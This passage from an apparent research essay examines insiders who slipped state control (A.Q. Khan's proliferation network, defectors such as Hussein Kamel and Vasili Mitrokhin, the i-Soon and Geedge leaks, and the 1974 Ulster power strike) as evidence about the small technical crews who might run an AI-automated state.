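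The number of keys needed also affects how much a refusal counts. An American missile squadron has five launch centres, each with a crew of two, and orders from any two centres are enough to launch its missiles. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, pointed out that the launch would go ahead even if three crews refused, so four of the five would have to refuse to prevent it. The rule has a military purpose, since an enemy attack might destroy some of the centres.

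Suppose each of five key holders has a 30 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others. If any two can carry it out, refusals will stop it 3 percent of the time. If three are needed, refusals will stop it 16 percent of the time, and if all five are needed, 83 percent. Requiring more key holders also makes it more likely that someone's illness will block a lawful order, so a ruler can choose a low threshold and give efficiency as the reason.

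A ruler who can replace key holders has less to fear from their refusal. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening. The refusals did considerable political damage to Nixon, but they didn't stop the order. They would have been harder to get around if carrying out the order had required a rare skill, as the work of an operating crew might.

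These rules can also prevent disobedience that serves the public. An effective two-person rule would have hindered Snowden as much as a foreign spy. It would have protected legitimate secrets, but also one of the programs he exposed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 went beyond what Congress had authorized.

A two-person rule benefits the public only if at least one of the people who must consent is someone the ruler can't dismiss, such as a judge or an official who answers to the legislature. That person also has to understand what the order will do. Two engineers the ruler can dismiss can catch each other's sabotage, but they are poorly placed to stop the ruler. The same is true of two custodians of a model's weights if the chief executive can fire them both.

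## The A.Q. Khan network and the trusted technical insider

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb, worked with almost no separation of duties. He chose what to buy, his guards reported to him, and for years only the president could question his imports and exports. From 1987 to 2003 he and his business partners sold nuclear technology abroad. Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, calls this the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever.

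### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

Khan was born in Bhopal, India, in 1936, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and took a doctorate in Belgium. In 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch firm that did work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, describes how FDO obtained a limited security clearance for him, partly because his wife was thought to be Dutch. She was a South African with a British passport. The clearance did not cover Urenco's plant at Almelo, but he went there within a week of starting work and returned repeatedly with his employers' consent. FDO also had him translate secret designs, which gave him 16 days with them unsupervised.

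After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Pakistani officials told him to stay where he was and learn more. Dutch intelligence was already watching him, but American officials wanted to see what he would do next and persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. FDO moved him to less sensitive work in October 1975. At the end of that year he went to Pakistan on holiday and then resigned by letter.

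Khan appears to have taken with him designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and a list of about a hundred suppliers. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but he won his appeal two years later because officials had not served the summons properly. Breivik and Toft found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him at FDO or that he took the job in order to spy. If he had no plan to spy when he was hired, even a perfect background check in 1972 would have found nothing.

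Within about a year of his return, Khan was running a separate enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The Washington Post had identified him by 1979, as Mian (2007) recalls in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*. The laboratory became Khan Research Laboratories in 1981, and by the mid-1980s it could make weapons-grade uranium in quantity.

### Sales to Iran, North Korea and Libya

By then the laboratory was changing to a better centrifuge and had old ones to spare. According to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009), the first known sale took place in 1987, when the network's agents in Dubai gave Iranian officials a one-page handwritten price list. Iran paid about $3 million. A second deal in 1993–94 included parts for 500 used machines, and Iran made an initial payment of another $3 million.

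In 1990 a middleman also offered Khan's help to Iraq for $5 million in advance. An Iraqi official warned that the offer might be a Western trap, and the Gulf War ended any further dealings.

North Korea received about 20 centrifuges beginning in the late 1990s. Pakistan was buying ballistic missiles from North Korea at the time, and Khan's laboratory was in charge of developing them, so secret military cargo was already moving between the two countries.

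Libya was the Khan network's biggest customer and paid at least $100 million. It first contacted Khan in 1997, later ordered 10,000 centrifuges, and received most of a bomb design in a bag from an Islamabad dry cleaner. The network made many of the parts for Libya in workshops outside Pakistan. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* (MacCalman, 2016) links the network to middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries.

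### The BBC China and the confession

In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a German-owned ship, to an Italian port and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. (They missed a consignment from Turkey, which reached Tripoli in March 2004.) Libya had been talking secretly with Britain since the spring of 2003 about giving up its weapons programmes. That December it renounced them and revealed much more about its suppliers.

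Some of A.Q. Khan's own insiders were disloyal. *Eating Grass* (Feroz Hassan Khan, 2012), a history by a former director in Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, recounts how a Swiss family of suppliers sold information to the CIA. A former partner also helped blackmail A.Q. Khan's manager in Dubai by threatening to expose him to the Americans. A.Q. Khan wrote to the president of Sri Lanka, as a Pakistani official, to ask for help recovering the money.

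On September 24, 2003, the CIA's director showed evidence against Khan to Pervez Musharraf, the general who had ruled Pakistan since a coup in 1999. Musharraf put Khan under house arrest on January 31, 2004. On February 4 Khan confessed on television, in English, and said that the government had never authorized his activities. Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

Investigators questioned at least 26 people in Pakistan, but prosecutors apparently charged none of them, according to *End of AQ network* (2009). Pakistan let foreign investigators send Khan written questions but not meet him. He later retracted his confession. A court freed him from house arrest in February 2009, and he received a state funeral when he died in 2021.

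### How Khan escaped control

Khan reported directly to the country's leader or, later, to the head of the army. Two army directorates dealt with nuclear matters, but neither had legal authority to audit him. Musharraf later defended the lack of an outside audit, saying that otherwise "we would have been unable to move ahead."

Pakistan had to get much of its equipment past foreign export controls, so officials expected false paperwork, foreign bank accounts and unexplained flights. This let Khan order more than the programme needed and sell the rest. In the mid-1980s Western intelligence agencies noticed that he was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan could use, but they didn't understand why. Customs officers did not inspect his incoming or outgoing cargo.

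The laboratory's security staff could expect money and privileges as long as Khan considered them indispensable. Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the military's main spy agency, had orders to protect him from foreign spies, not to investigate him. In 1989 its chief told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan that the scientist was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai. The president responded by warning the scientist to be careful and to stay away from the ISI.

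Compartmentalization made this worse. General Muhammad Zia ul-Haq, who ruled from 1977 to 1988, ordered more of it to keep out American spies, but it also kept Pakistani officials from learning what Khan was doing. Few of them could have judged his orders for parts anyway. The people best able to say how many parts an enrichment plant needs were Khan's own staff and the scientists of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, his main competitor.

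Several Pakistani governments looked into Khan's affairs. General Jehangir Karamat, then army chief, ordered an audit in 1996, but politicians soon dropped it, probably because they feared publicity for a weapons programme that was still secret. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif ordered another in 1998, and the ISI produced hundreds of pages on Khan's assets. A third inquiry, in 2000, found $8 million in bank accounts and a $10 million hotel in Timbuktu. A former official of Pakistan's anti-corruption bureau said the bureau lacked the political power to indict a national hero. An indictment might also have implicated other officials.

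Unexplained wealth is normally a warning sign, but Islamabad society had known about A.Q. Khan's wealth for years and attributed it to ordinary corruption. Feroz Hassan Khan adds that many people who saw the malpractice were benefiting from it. The army also gained, because the laboratory made conventional weapons for it.

In 2000 the ISI raided an aircraft that Khan's laboratory had chartered to fly to North Korea but found nothing, apparently because someone had warned him. That autumn he refused to explain plans for a secret flight with refuelling stops in Iran, and Musharraf decided to remove him. Even then, the government retired him with a ceremony in March 2001 and made him an adviser with the rank of minister.

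### Rivalry with the Atomic Energy Commission

In principle, the Commission could have acted as a check on A.Q. Khan. Zia encouraged its chairman, Munir Ahmad Khan, to report on the laboratory. The Commission and some of its younger scientists working at the laboratory repeatedly warned the government that A.Q. Khan would cause a huge embarrassment unless someone examined his accounts and foreign activities. Officials dismissed the warnings as professional jealousy.

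This was an understandable mistake. Khan's laboratory employed at least 20 journalists to praise it and disparage the Commission, and the Commission did the same on a smaller scale. A competitor's warning is hard to use unless someone neutral can check it, and nobody neutral had access to the laboratory.

The rivalry also gave A.Q. Khan reasons to break the rules. He hid his purchases partly so the Commission wouldn't find out. Feroz Hassan Khan argues that A.Q. Khan gave North Korea centrifuges mainly to speed up the missile deliveries, because the Commission was developing a missile too. A.Q. Khan's missile flew first, in April 1998, about a year before the Commission's was ready.

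The next month the two organizations competed to run Pakistan's first nuclear tests. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes a meeting where the Commission promised Sharif it could be ready in ten days, a schedule Khan would have struggled to match.

Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission had the expertise to check the work of Khan's team, but it had no power to inspect anything, and its members wanted the team's budget and fame. On balance the rivalry probably loosened control, but it also gave Pakistan a substitute for Khan's team. The Commission went on to develop the country's first generation of nuclear weapons, according to Breivik and Toft, and Khan's importance was declining by the late 1990s.

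Much of this history comes from people who took part in the feud. Feroz Hassan Khan warns that journalists friendly to each side wrote slanted accounts. In *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb*, Ahmed reassesses what each side contributed, but Noor (2023) notes in *Book Review* that one of the book's main new sources is an interview with Munir Ahmad Khan.

### Who in Pakistan knew

Pakistan's official account is that Khan acted for his own gain, without the knowledge of his military or civilian superiors. Clary largely agrees. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, summarized his thesis as saying that there was no proof the state knew of the transfers, and that the dangers were too great and the benefits too small for it to take part. Feroz Hassan Khan, who had worked for Pakistan's nuclear command, was one of Clary's advisers, so their accounts are not fully independent.

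The sale to Libya fits this view best. Pakistan had no military or ideological reason to help Libya in 1997, and after September 2001 it would have been risking its alliance with the United States for only $100 million. Much of the work for Libya also took place after Musharraf had removed Khan from the laboratory.

Others think that the sales were state policy and that Khan took the blame. ORF America's *The collective complicity for AQ Khan* calls the idea of a rogue network a "useful fiction" and cites financial flows, public notices and officials' recollections. Pakistan's government openly advertised that it could export nuclear equipment. At an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, Khan's staff handed out brochures for nuclear products and said that the government had approved the export of everything on offer.

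Military transport planes also flew between Pakistan and North Korea and probably carried some of the centrifuges. Hwang Jang Yop, a senior North Korean defector, said the two countries had agreed in 1996 to exchange missiles for enrichment technology. That year Pakistan had only enough foreign currency for three weeks of imports, and many analysts therefore doubt it could have paid for the missiles in cash.

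Pakistan says it paid $210 million, about a quarter of the $819 million reported for its arms imports in 1995–96, so it could probably have afforded this. The planes were also carrying conventional weapons under an agreement between the two governments, so a photograph of one in Pyongyang can't show who approved everything on board. But the flights make it hard to believe that Khan acted without any help from the military.

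A third view is that some military leaders knew what Khan was doing and let him continue. Two American officials said that General Mirza Aslam Beg, who led the army from 1988 to 1991, had told them Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran. Beg denies authorizing any transfer, but Breivik and Toft report that he later admitted Khan had told him about a shipment of used centrifuges and had assured him they would be of little help to Iran in the short run. Beg also refused to let Benazir Bhutto, the prime minister for part of that time, visit the laboratory.

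The president, the prime minister and the army chief competed for power from 1988 to 1999, when Khan made most of his deals, so it is hard to say what "the state" wanted. Quartz's *For Islam and against America what fuelled Pakistan's nuclear black market* also links the transfers to periods of severe tension between civilians and the military.

The most direct allegation against senior officers is in a letter dated July 15, 1998, apparently from Jon Byong Ho, a senior North Korean party official. It tells Khan that $3 million has already gone to Karamat, and that $500,000 and three sets of jewellery have gone to another general, Zulfiqar Khan. It then asks for "agreed documents" and components. Rediff (2011) reported that both men deny the allegations.

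Khan gave the letter to the British journalist Simon Henderson to show that he had not been a rogue operator, according to Maclean's *North Korea paid Pakistani officials for nuclear weapons technology*. The Washington Post published it in 2011. Some Western intelligence officials think it is authentic and Pakistani officials call it a fake, but nobody has independently verified the details, according to Fox News' *Claims NKorea paid for Pakistani nuclear know-how*.

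Khan had an obvious motive to produce such a letter, and General Karamat had ordered the 1996 audit of Khan's laboratory. Even if the letter is genuine, it is better evidence of corrupt officers than of state policy, since North Korea would not need to bribe generals who were carrying out their government's policy.

The answer may differ by customer. The most likely explanation for the sales to Iran and North Korea seems to be that some officers tolerated them, while the Libyan sale looks like Khan's private business.

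### Why the government could not punish him

If generals approved some of the sales, Khan was not disloyal to them in making those sales. But he did lasting damage to Pakistan's foreign policy. In 2006 the United States refused Pakistan a civil nuclear agreement like the one it had just concluded with India, because of Pakistan's record of spreading nuclear technology.

The concentration hypothesis predicts the government's repeated retreats, but by 2001 Khan's skills were probably no longer the reason for them. His successor, Javed Mirza, took over the laboratory without any apparent crisis. Mirza then complained that Khan was spending hours with his former staff, and the Strategic Plans Division banned Khan from visiting.

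Khan's knowledge of other people's secrets protected him for longer. When investigators confronted him in 2003, he reportedly told them that every army chief since Zia had known of his activities, and that he would expose everyone involved if the government indicted him. His daughter Dina later said that the family had his written account abroad and would release it if someone killed him or he disappeared. The government considered both a public and a closed trial but rejected them, partly because a public trial might have revealed national secrets. An engineer who had run a surveillance system for decades could be protected in the same way, because they would know whom the ruler had spied on and which officials had profited.

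Measures against coups would probably not have caught Khan, because he was not plotting one. He had no troops, and Musharraf could remove him peacefully, with a ceremony. He kept his laboratory through the coups of 1977 and 1999, as one would expect if experts with rare skills have little to fear from a new ruler.

We can't tell from Khan's case alone how often trusted experts misuse their access. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission is a rough comparison, because its scientists also held nuclear secrets but worked under regular audits. By 2007, nobody had accused the Commission of dealing with Libya, which suggests the audits may have mattered. But Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, an engineer who had designed a reactor for the Commission, met Osama bin Laden in 2001, after he retired. Pakistan has since required its strategic organizations to re-employ retired scientists who have sensitive knowledge.

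## Defectors who carried concentrated state knowledge

A.Q. Khan stayed in Pakistan, where the government could confine him to his house and decide which foreigners questioned him. A ruler loses that control when an official defects to another state, usually taking knowledge along. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes and its main security agency before he defected to Jordan in August 1995. His case is therefore also a test of how far a ruler can rely on family.

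### Saddam's son-in-law

Kamel was a second lieutenant in the palace guard when Saddam became president in 1979. In 1983 he married Saddam's eldest daughter and took over the Special Security Organization, which watched the other agencies. He later supervised the Republican Guard too. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report by the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion, calls this an unprecedented level of trust for one person. From 1987 he also ran the arms industry, including the secret nuclear programme, although he had no technical training.

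Kamel was exempt from most checks because he was family. He could have anyone fired or placed under suspicion, and hardly anyone looked at his spending. But being family also gave him a dangerous rival in Saddam's elder son Uday, who was moving into weapons repair. Baram (1995), in *Turmoil in Iraq*, considers this feud the most important reason for the defection. Kamel also had reason to think he might be dismissed next, because in May and July 1995 Saddam had replaced two relatives, the ministers of the interior and defence, with outsiders.

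Iraqi intelligence compiled its list of warning signs after Hussein Kamel had defected. Its secret review, available as the Wilson Center's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995), says that he had surrounded himself with officials loyal to him and had always been wary of the intelligence service. Saddam had ordered presidential auditors to supervise Kamel's industries, and the Special Security Organization had started investigating Kamel, his relatives and his contacts. The review treats the investigation as a sign that he would flee, but it may have been one of his reasons for fleeing, since he had once run that organization and was better placed than most to notice that it was watching him.

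Hussein Kamel drove to Jordan in a convoy of luxury cars with about thirty people, including his brother, who had married another of Saddam's daughters. The border crossing took less than fifteen minutes. Bulgaria was expecting the group for trade talks, which may be why nobody stopped them. Half of the group then went home instead of asking for asylum.

### What Kamel told the inspectors

On August 22 Kamel met for three hours in Amman with officials from UNSCOM, the United Nations commission set up to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, he said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons and that "not a single missile" was left. But Iraq had kept what it needed to start again, including missile blueprints, moulds and nuclear designs on microfiche. A guard force had also hidden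 two missile launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. Kamel couldn't say where, but he named two people who knew, one of them Saddam's younger son Qusay.

Kamel knew a lot about people and places but less about the work. He confirmed which site had designed the centrifuges, and he recognized a leaked letter as a forgery. But he forgot the names of scientists and diseases, and he denied that Iraq had begun a crash programme to build a bomb after August 1990, though the Iraqi government had already admitted it. He also said there had been no flight tests of chemical warheads, then said there might have been one. At the end of September, Iraq admitted to three such tests. He may have been protecting himself, or may not have known. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, quotes a witness who recalled similar doubts about whether Kamel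 was in a position to know what had happened to the chemical weapons.

Iraq made its most important admission before this interview. In early August it had been threatening to stop cooperating with inspectors unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that Iraq dropped the deadline on August 14. Three days later it admitted for the first time that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Saddam's government seems to have assumed that Kamel would tell everything, so his escape did much of the damage before he had said a word to the inspectors. (He may have talked to others first. Fischer, in *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, an interview for Time magazine, reported that Kamel had met CIA officials, which Kamel denied.)

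### The documents in the chicken house

On August 20, as the inspectors were leaving Baghdad, an Iraqi general asked them to stop at a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house they found boxes containing more than half a million pages on Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq's leaders said Kamel had hidden this information without their knowledge.

*Regime Strategic Intent* gives a different account. Kamel and Qusay had organized the concealment together in 1991, and the security services had kept the papers in Baghdad. When Kamel fled, a colonel took them to another farm and spent nearly two days burning them. He had destroyed about a quarter when new orders came to move the rest to Kamel's farm and blame him. The inspectors noticed pebbles among the dust on the boxes, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them.

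Even this release was selective. According to PBS, the biological files described research but contained nothing on putting germs into weapons. But inspectors became convinced from the documents that Iraq's highest officials had directed the deception, and began searching places linked to them. The UN destroyed Iraq's main biological weapons plant in 1996.

Saddam had hidden his weapons programmes, which made them more dependent on individuals. In 1991 he told scientists to "preserve plans in their minds". He also ordered state companies to stop the most important scientists from leaving the country. Inspectors can't seize what a scientist remembers, but that knowledge makes the scientist more valuable to a foreign government.

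### Kamel's return and death

On the day Jordan announced Kamel's asylum, a senior American official said that even Saddam's closest advisers were deciding that he was ruining the country (White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official*, 1995). But Kamel could not build a movement against Saddam. Most of the Iraqi opposition distrusted or rejected him, and Jordan's king soon became less enthusiastic. Baram points out that Kamel had helped build a security system that he could not dismantle.

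Saddam replaced Kamel easily. One of Kamel's advisers took over the arms industry, and the scientists who had led the missile, nuclear and biological work kept their positions, so Iraq still had the people who could do the work. Saddam also required Qusay's permission for any troop movement near Baghdad.

On February 19, 1996, Kamel told a French news agency that he was thinking of going home. A summary of the interview survives in captured Iraqi files under the misleading title *Report written by General Husayn Kamil Hasan requesting permission to return* (1996). The Independent wrote that, because of an amnesty, he was "probably in no immediate danger". Within days of Kamel's return, Saddam's daughters divorced him and his brother, and relatives led by their uncle, Ali Hasan al-Majid, came to reclaim the tribe's honour. Kamel, his brother, their father, their sister and her children died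 in the shooting that followed. Saddam endorsed the killings but said he would have prevented them if he had known.

Family ties didn't keep Kamel loyal, and they had helped him gain more power than Saddam would probably have given an outsider. But most of the family stayed with Saddam, and some of them killed for him. A ruler's relatives have nowhere else to go, as Kamel discovered in Jordan, but they also compete for the succession, which an outside engineer has no chance of winning.

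### An archivist with twelve years of notes

Vasili Mitrokhin had better access to the Soviet Union's secrets than most of the people who ran it, though he never had any power there. From 1972 to 1984 he was a senior archivist for the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, and he oversaw the transfer of its archive from the Lubyanka, the KGB's headquarters in central Moscow, to a new building outside the city. The Churchill Archives Centre's *The Papers of Vasiliy Mitrokhin (1922–2004)* says that he had unlimited access to hundreds of thousands of files.

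The KGB compartmentalized its operations, so an officer who ran spies in Canada was not supposed to know about those in France. But the records of all these operations went to one archive, where Vasili Mitrokhin handled them. His position resembled that of the system administrators at the NSA, who included Edward Snowden.

Mitrokhin took notes on the files and carried them out in his jacket, shoes and socks. According to a 2025 review of Gordon Corera's biography in a CIA journal, he told nobody, not even his wife and son, and security at the Lubyanka was much laxer than one might imagine. He typed up the notes at his country house and buried them there in milk churns, The Spectator Australia reports. After he retired in 1984, he arranged much of the material by country in ten typed volumes.

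Mitrokhin had wanted to expose the KGB's crimes since the 1970s, but he couldn't get his papers out until the Soviet Union had collapsed. On March 24, 1992, after the Americans had turned him down, he walked into the British embassy in a Baltic capital. In April he brought British officers more than 2,000 closely typed pages and told them he wanted to do as much damage as possible to the old KGB and the party elite, according to *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000) by Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee. He also resented the KGB because he felt it would have done more for his sick son if he had been more important. Later that year Britain secretly brought him and his family out of Russia.

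Mitrokhin's notes led to 3,500 counterintelligence reports, which identified 1,000 KGB agents and went to 36 countries, according to Judd (2025). In the United States, the notes helped convict Robert Lipka, a former NSA clerk who had sold secrets to the KGB in the 1960s. When a German magazine reported in 1996 that a defector had brought the names of hundreds of spies, a spokeswoman for Russian intelligence ridiculed the story. She said defectors might know two or three names but not hundreds, which would have been true if the service had been properly compartmentalized.

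Some of what Mitrokhin brought was already suspected. Melita Norwood, the British spy whose exposure caused a scandal in 1999, had lost her security clearance in 1951. An investigation in 1965 convinced Britain's Security Service that she had spied in the 1940s, but it had no evidence it could use in court. Mitrokhin's notes confirmed the suspicion but didn't provide such evidence, because he had brought no original KGB documents. His handwritten notes remain classified, and the Churchill Archives Centre says it can't establish whether the typed versions are accurate. Intelligence agencies, which could check names against their own records, valued the notes highly. The CIA called them the biggest counterintelligence windfall of the postwar period.

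### A cipher clerk and a presidential engineer

People who handle a government's communications can learn many secrets without high rank. Igor Gouzenko was a 26-year-old lieutenant who encoded and decoded messages for Soviet military intelligence at the embassy in Ottawa. He worked behind steel doors and barred windows. The rules required cipher clerks to live inside the embassy, but his superior, Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, let him rent a flat in the city with his wife and small son.

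Moscow ordered Gouzenko home in September 1944, but Zabotin needed him and arranged for him to stay, the sort of concession the concentration hypothesis predicts. By the time a replacement arrived, Gouzenko had had a year to get used to Canada and worry about going back. On September 5, 1945, he walked out with 109 documents. A newspaper and several government offices turned him away, and the next night Soviet security men broke into his flat while the family hid with neighbours. Canada took him in only after the break-in. His papers exposed a spy ring that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project, and Fred Rose, a member of Canada's parliament. The Soviet authorities sent Zabotin to a labour camp.

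Gleb Karakulov was a captain in the Federal Protective Service, the agency that guards Vladimir Putin and runs his telephones. He set up secure communications wherever Putin or the prime minister went and made more than 180 trips between 2009 and 2022. On October 14, 2022, during a summit in Kazakhstan, he told colleagues he was ill, then flew to Istanbul with his wife and daughter. He said he could not keep serving a man he regarded as a war criminal.

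In interviews published in April 2023, Karakulov described Putin as isolated and afraid for his life. He said Putin did not use a mobile phone or the internet, often travelled by special train, and had identical offices in several cities so that nobody could tell from a broadcast where he was. If Karakulov gave a foreign government details of the equipment, nobody has made them public.

In both cases the employer guarded the equipment better than the person. Both men travelled abroad for work and had their wives and children with them when they fled, so the state had lost its most obvious hostages. Travel restrictions like those China recently placed on AI researchers and some executives' families would close this gap. An operating crew would be easier to confine than a communications team, because a data centre doesn't travel with the ruler to summits. But confinement would not have stopped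 Mitrokhin from copying files, or Kamel from leaving, since he could order his own convoy.

### Comparing the damage

| Defector | Position | Main motive | Time undetected | Main damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gouzenko, 1945 | Junior cipher clerk | Fear of going home | About a year | One spy ring |
| Mitrokhin, 1992 | Senior archivist, retired | Disgust with the KGB | Twenty years | About 1,000 agents identified |
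| Kamel, 1995 | Minister and former security chief | Family feud, fear of losing power | Unclear, already under investigation | Forced disclosure of weapons programmes |
| Karakulov, 2022 | Captain and engineer | Opposition to the war in Ukraine | At most eight months | Ruler's travel and security habits |

How many secrets a defector could reveal depended less on rank than on breadth of access and time to collect evidence. Mitrokhin revealed more than Kamel did, and Gouzenko, a very junior officer, exposed people whom only a few of his superiors were supposed to know about. Kamel's rank still mattered, because the defection of the president's son-in-law showed Iraqi officials that the ruling family was divided.

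None of the four seems to have defected mainly for money. Baram cites a Saudi intelligence source who said Kamel feared losing his assets abroad, but Kamel was already one of the richest and most powerful men in Iraq. The small-crew hypothesis relies partly on the ruler's ability to pay twenty engineers extravagantly. High pay might deter people who would otherwise sell secrets, but it would probably have made no difference to Mitrokhin.

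The damage also depended on how much a government could change after discovering the loss. Moscow could replace the codes Gouzenko had used, and Putin's guards can change his routes. But Moscow could not change what its spies had already done, so Mitrokhin's notes were still valuable when some were decades old. In an automated state, administrators could replace passwords and signing keys within hours of an engineer's escape. But if the engineer knew which behaviour the surveillance model fails to detect, the regime would have to retrain the model, and the engineer may have been the only person who knew how.

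None of these defections brought down a regime by itself. Stalin ruled for more than seven years after Gouzenko's escape, and Putin won another term in 2024. The Soviet Union had already collapsed when Mitrokhin reached the British. Saddam stayed in power for almost eight years after Kamel fled, and that defection may have helped him in one respect. Tariq Aziz, his deputy prime minister, later said it was the turning point after which Saddam accepted a UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food. By 1998 the oil sales were bringing in $5.1 billion a year.

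Kamel's defection contributed a little to Saddam's eventual fall, though the United States would very probably have invaded without it. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had admitted making the nerve agent VX only after Kamel defected. Powell used this as evidence of Iraqi deception and did not mention that Kamel had also said the weapons no longer existed.

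A Syrian case shows a similar delay. Farid al-Madhan, a military police photographer known as "Caesar" until he revealed his name in February 2025, fled in 2013 after smuggling out tens of thousands of photographs, many showing people who had died in Bashar al-Asad's prisons. The photographs led to severe American sanctions, which took effect in 2020 and helped impoverish the state. Asad stayed in power until an armed offensive removed him in December 2024.

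This evidence weakens the claim that people who know a lot threaten the ruler's survival. Their knowledge can ruin operations and reputations, but removing a ruler takes people in a position to act on it, and defectors give up that position. Kamel would have been more dangerous to Saddam in command of the Republican Guard than at a press conference in Amman. Similarly, an engineer who could disable a security system from inside would be more dangerous before defecting than after. Fleeing might be the least harmful form of disloyalty available to the engineer, unless they left a hidden way back into the system.

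An official who uses inside knowledge to help overthrow the ruler is usually remembered as a plotter, not a defector, so a list of defectors leaves out many of the people whose knowledge was most dangerous.

### Defectors who never become known

The four cases in the table can't show what share of such attempts succeed, because they are a biased sample of people who got away and whose stories became public. People deterred by surveillance leave no trace, and governments often hide the cases of people they catch. East Germany executed Werner Teske, an officer from the same sector as Werner Stiller, for considering an escape. It kept the execution secret, so until its archives opened, an outsider would have known about Stiller's escape but not about Teske's death.

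Receiving governments keep defections secret too. Britain kept quiet about Mitrokhin for seven years and might have done so for longer if he hadn't wanted his material published. Some of the most useful insiders never defect, because a foreign service would rather they stayed in their jobs and kept reporting. Public cases may therefore make escape look easier than it is and leave out some of the worst losses.

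To estimate the risk from one member of an operating crew, we would need to know how many people had comparable access and stayed loyal. The Soviet Union employed many cipher clerks, and very few are known to have fled with documents. That could mean that nearly all were loyal, that they were well guarded, or that most who wanted to leave never got a posting abroad.

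## Leaks and strikes by small technical crews

Technicians who are never posted abroad can still copy files at work or stop working. Neither requires a plot to replace the ruler, and one person may be enough to leak files.

### The i-Soon files

On February 16, 2024, someone posted internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government clients, on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Security Management's *Massive Data Leak Reveals Methods and Targets of Chinese Government* reports that the leak contained more than 570 documents and that two employees confirmed they were real. The files included contracts, product manuals, staff lists and chat messages. According to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024), many documents listed how much access i-Soon had gained to each target and what kinds of data it had exposed, but the leak did not include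 the stolen data itself.

Nobody has publicly established who leaked the files. An analyst quoted in PBS's *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* thought the leaker could have been a rival intelligence service, a dissatisfied insider or a rival contractor. i-Soon's staff complained about low pay in the chats, which is consistent with a leak by an unhappy employee, but an outside hacker would have obtained the same chats.

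Chinese police opened an investigation, and i-Soon's managers reportedly told staff to carry on as normal. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight of the company's employees and two Chinese police officers with hacking. The prosecutors said i-Soon had billed its government clients between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Britain imposed sanctions on the company that December. It is unclear how much the leak contributed to the charges or the sanctions.

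The leak probably hurt the Chinese state less than it hurt i-Soon. Foreign governments learned more about who had hacked them, but China's security services could hire other contractors. *The i-Soon-Leaks, part 2*, a report by Germany's domestic intelligence agency (BfV), describes the supply of such contractors as "limitless".

### The Geedge files

Geedge Networks sells internet censorship systems to governments. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, co-founded the company. On September 11, 2025, a hacktivist collective published about 600 gigabytes of its internal files. The leak contained more than 100,000 documents, including program code and staff communications, according to *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026).

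The files had left Geedge long before that. InterSecLab, a digital security group, spent nine months indexing and translating them for its report *Internet Coup* (2025), which came out the same month, so it must have had them by about the end of 2024. Who took them is not publicly known, and it could have been an employee or an intruder.

Geedge's clients included Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025). Geedge also helped Myanmar's military junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

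InterSecLab points out that a government can now buy this kind of censorship instead of spending years developing it. But the buyer depends on engineers in another country whom it has not vetted, and a single leak can expose several governments at once. Outsiders can also search the published code for ways around the firewall. Geedge can fix any faults they find, but it has to do so in every country that uses the system.

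Neither leak is known to have shut down a surveillance or censorship system, but the people who run such a system can shut it down by refusing to work.

### Power workers in Northern Ireland

In May 1974 a two-week strike brought down Northern Ireland's government, an Executive in which Protestant unionists shared power with Catholic nationalists. The Ulster Workers' Council, a small Protestant group, called the strike because it objected to power-sharing and to a planned council with the Irish Republic.

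Most people went to work on the first morning of the Ulster Workers' Council strike. In *Fourteen May Days*, Anderson (1994) considers the Council a failure everywhere except in the power stations, where its supporters had cut supply to 60 percent by lunchtime. The power cuts closed factories whose workers had not wanted to strike, and Protestant paramilitaries frightened many other workers into staying at home. By May 20, electricity generation was down to about a third of normal (Melaugh, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*).

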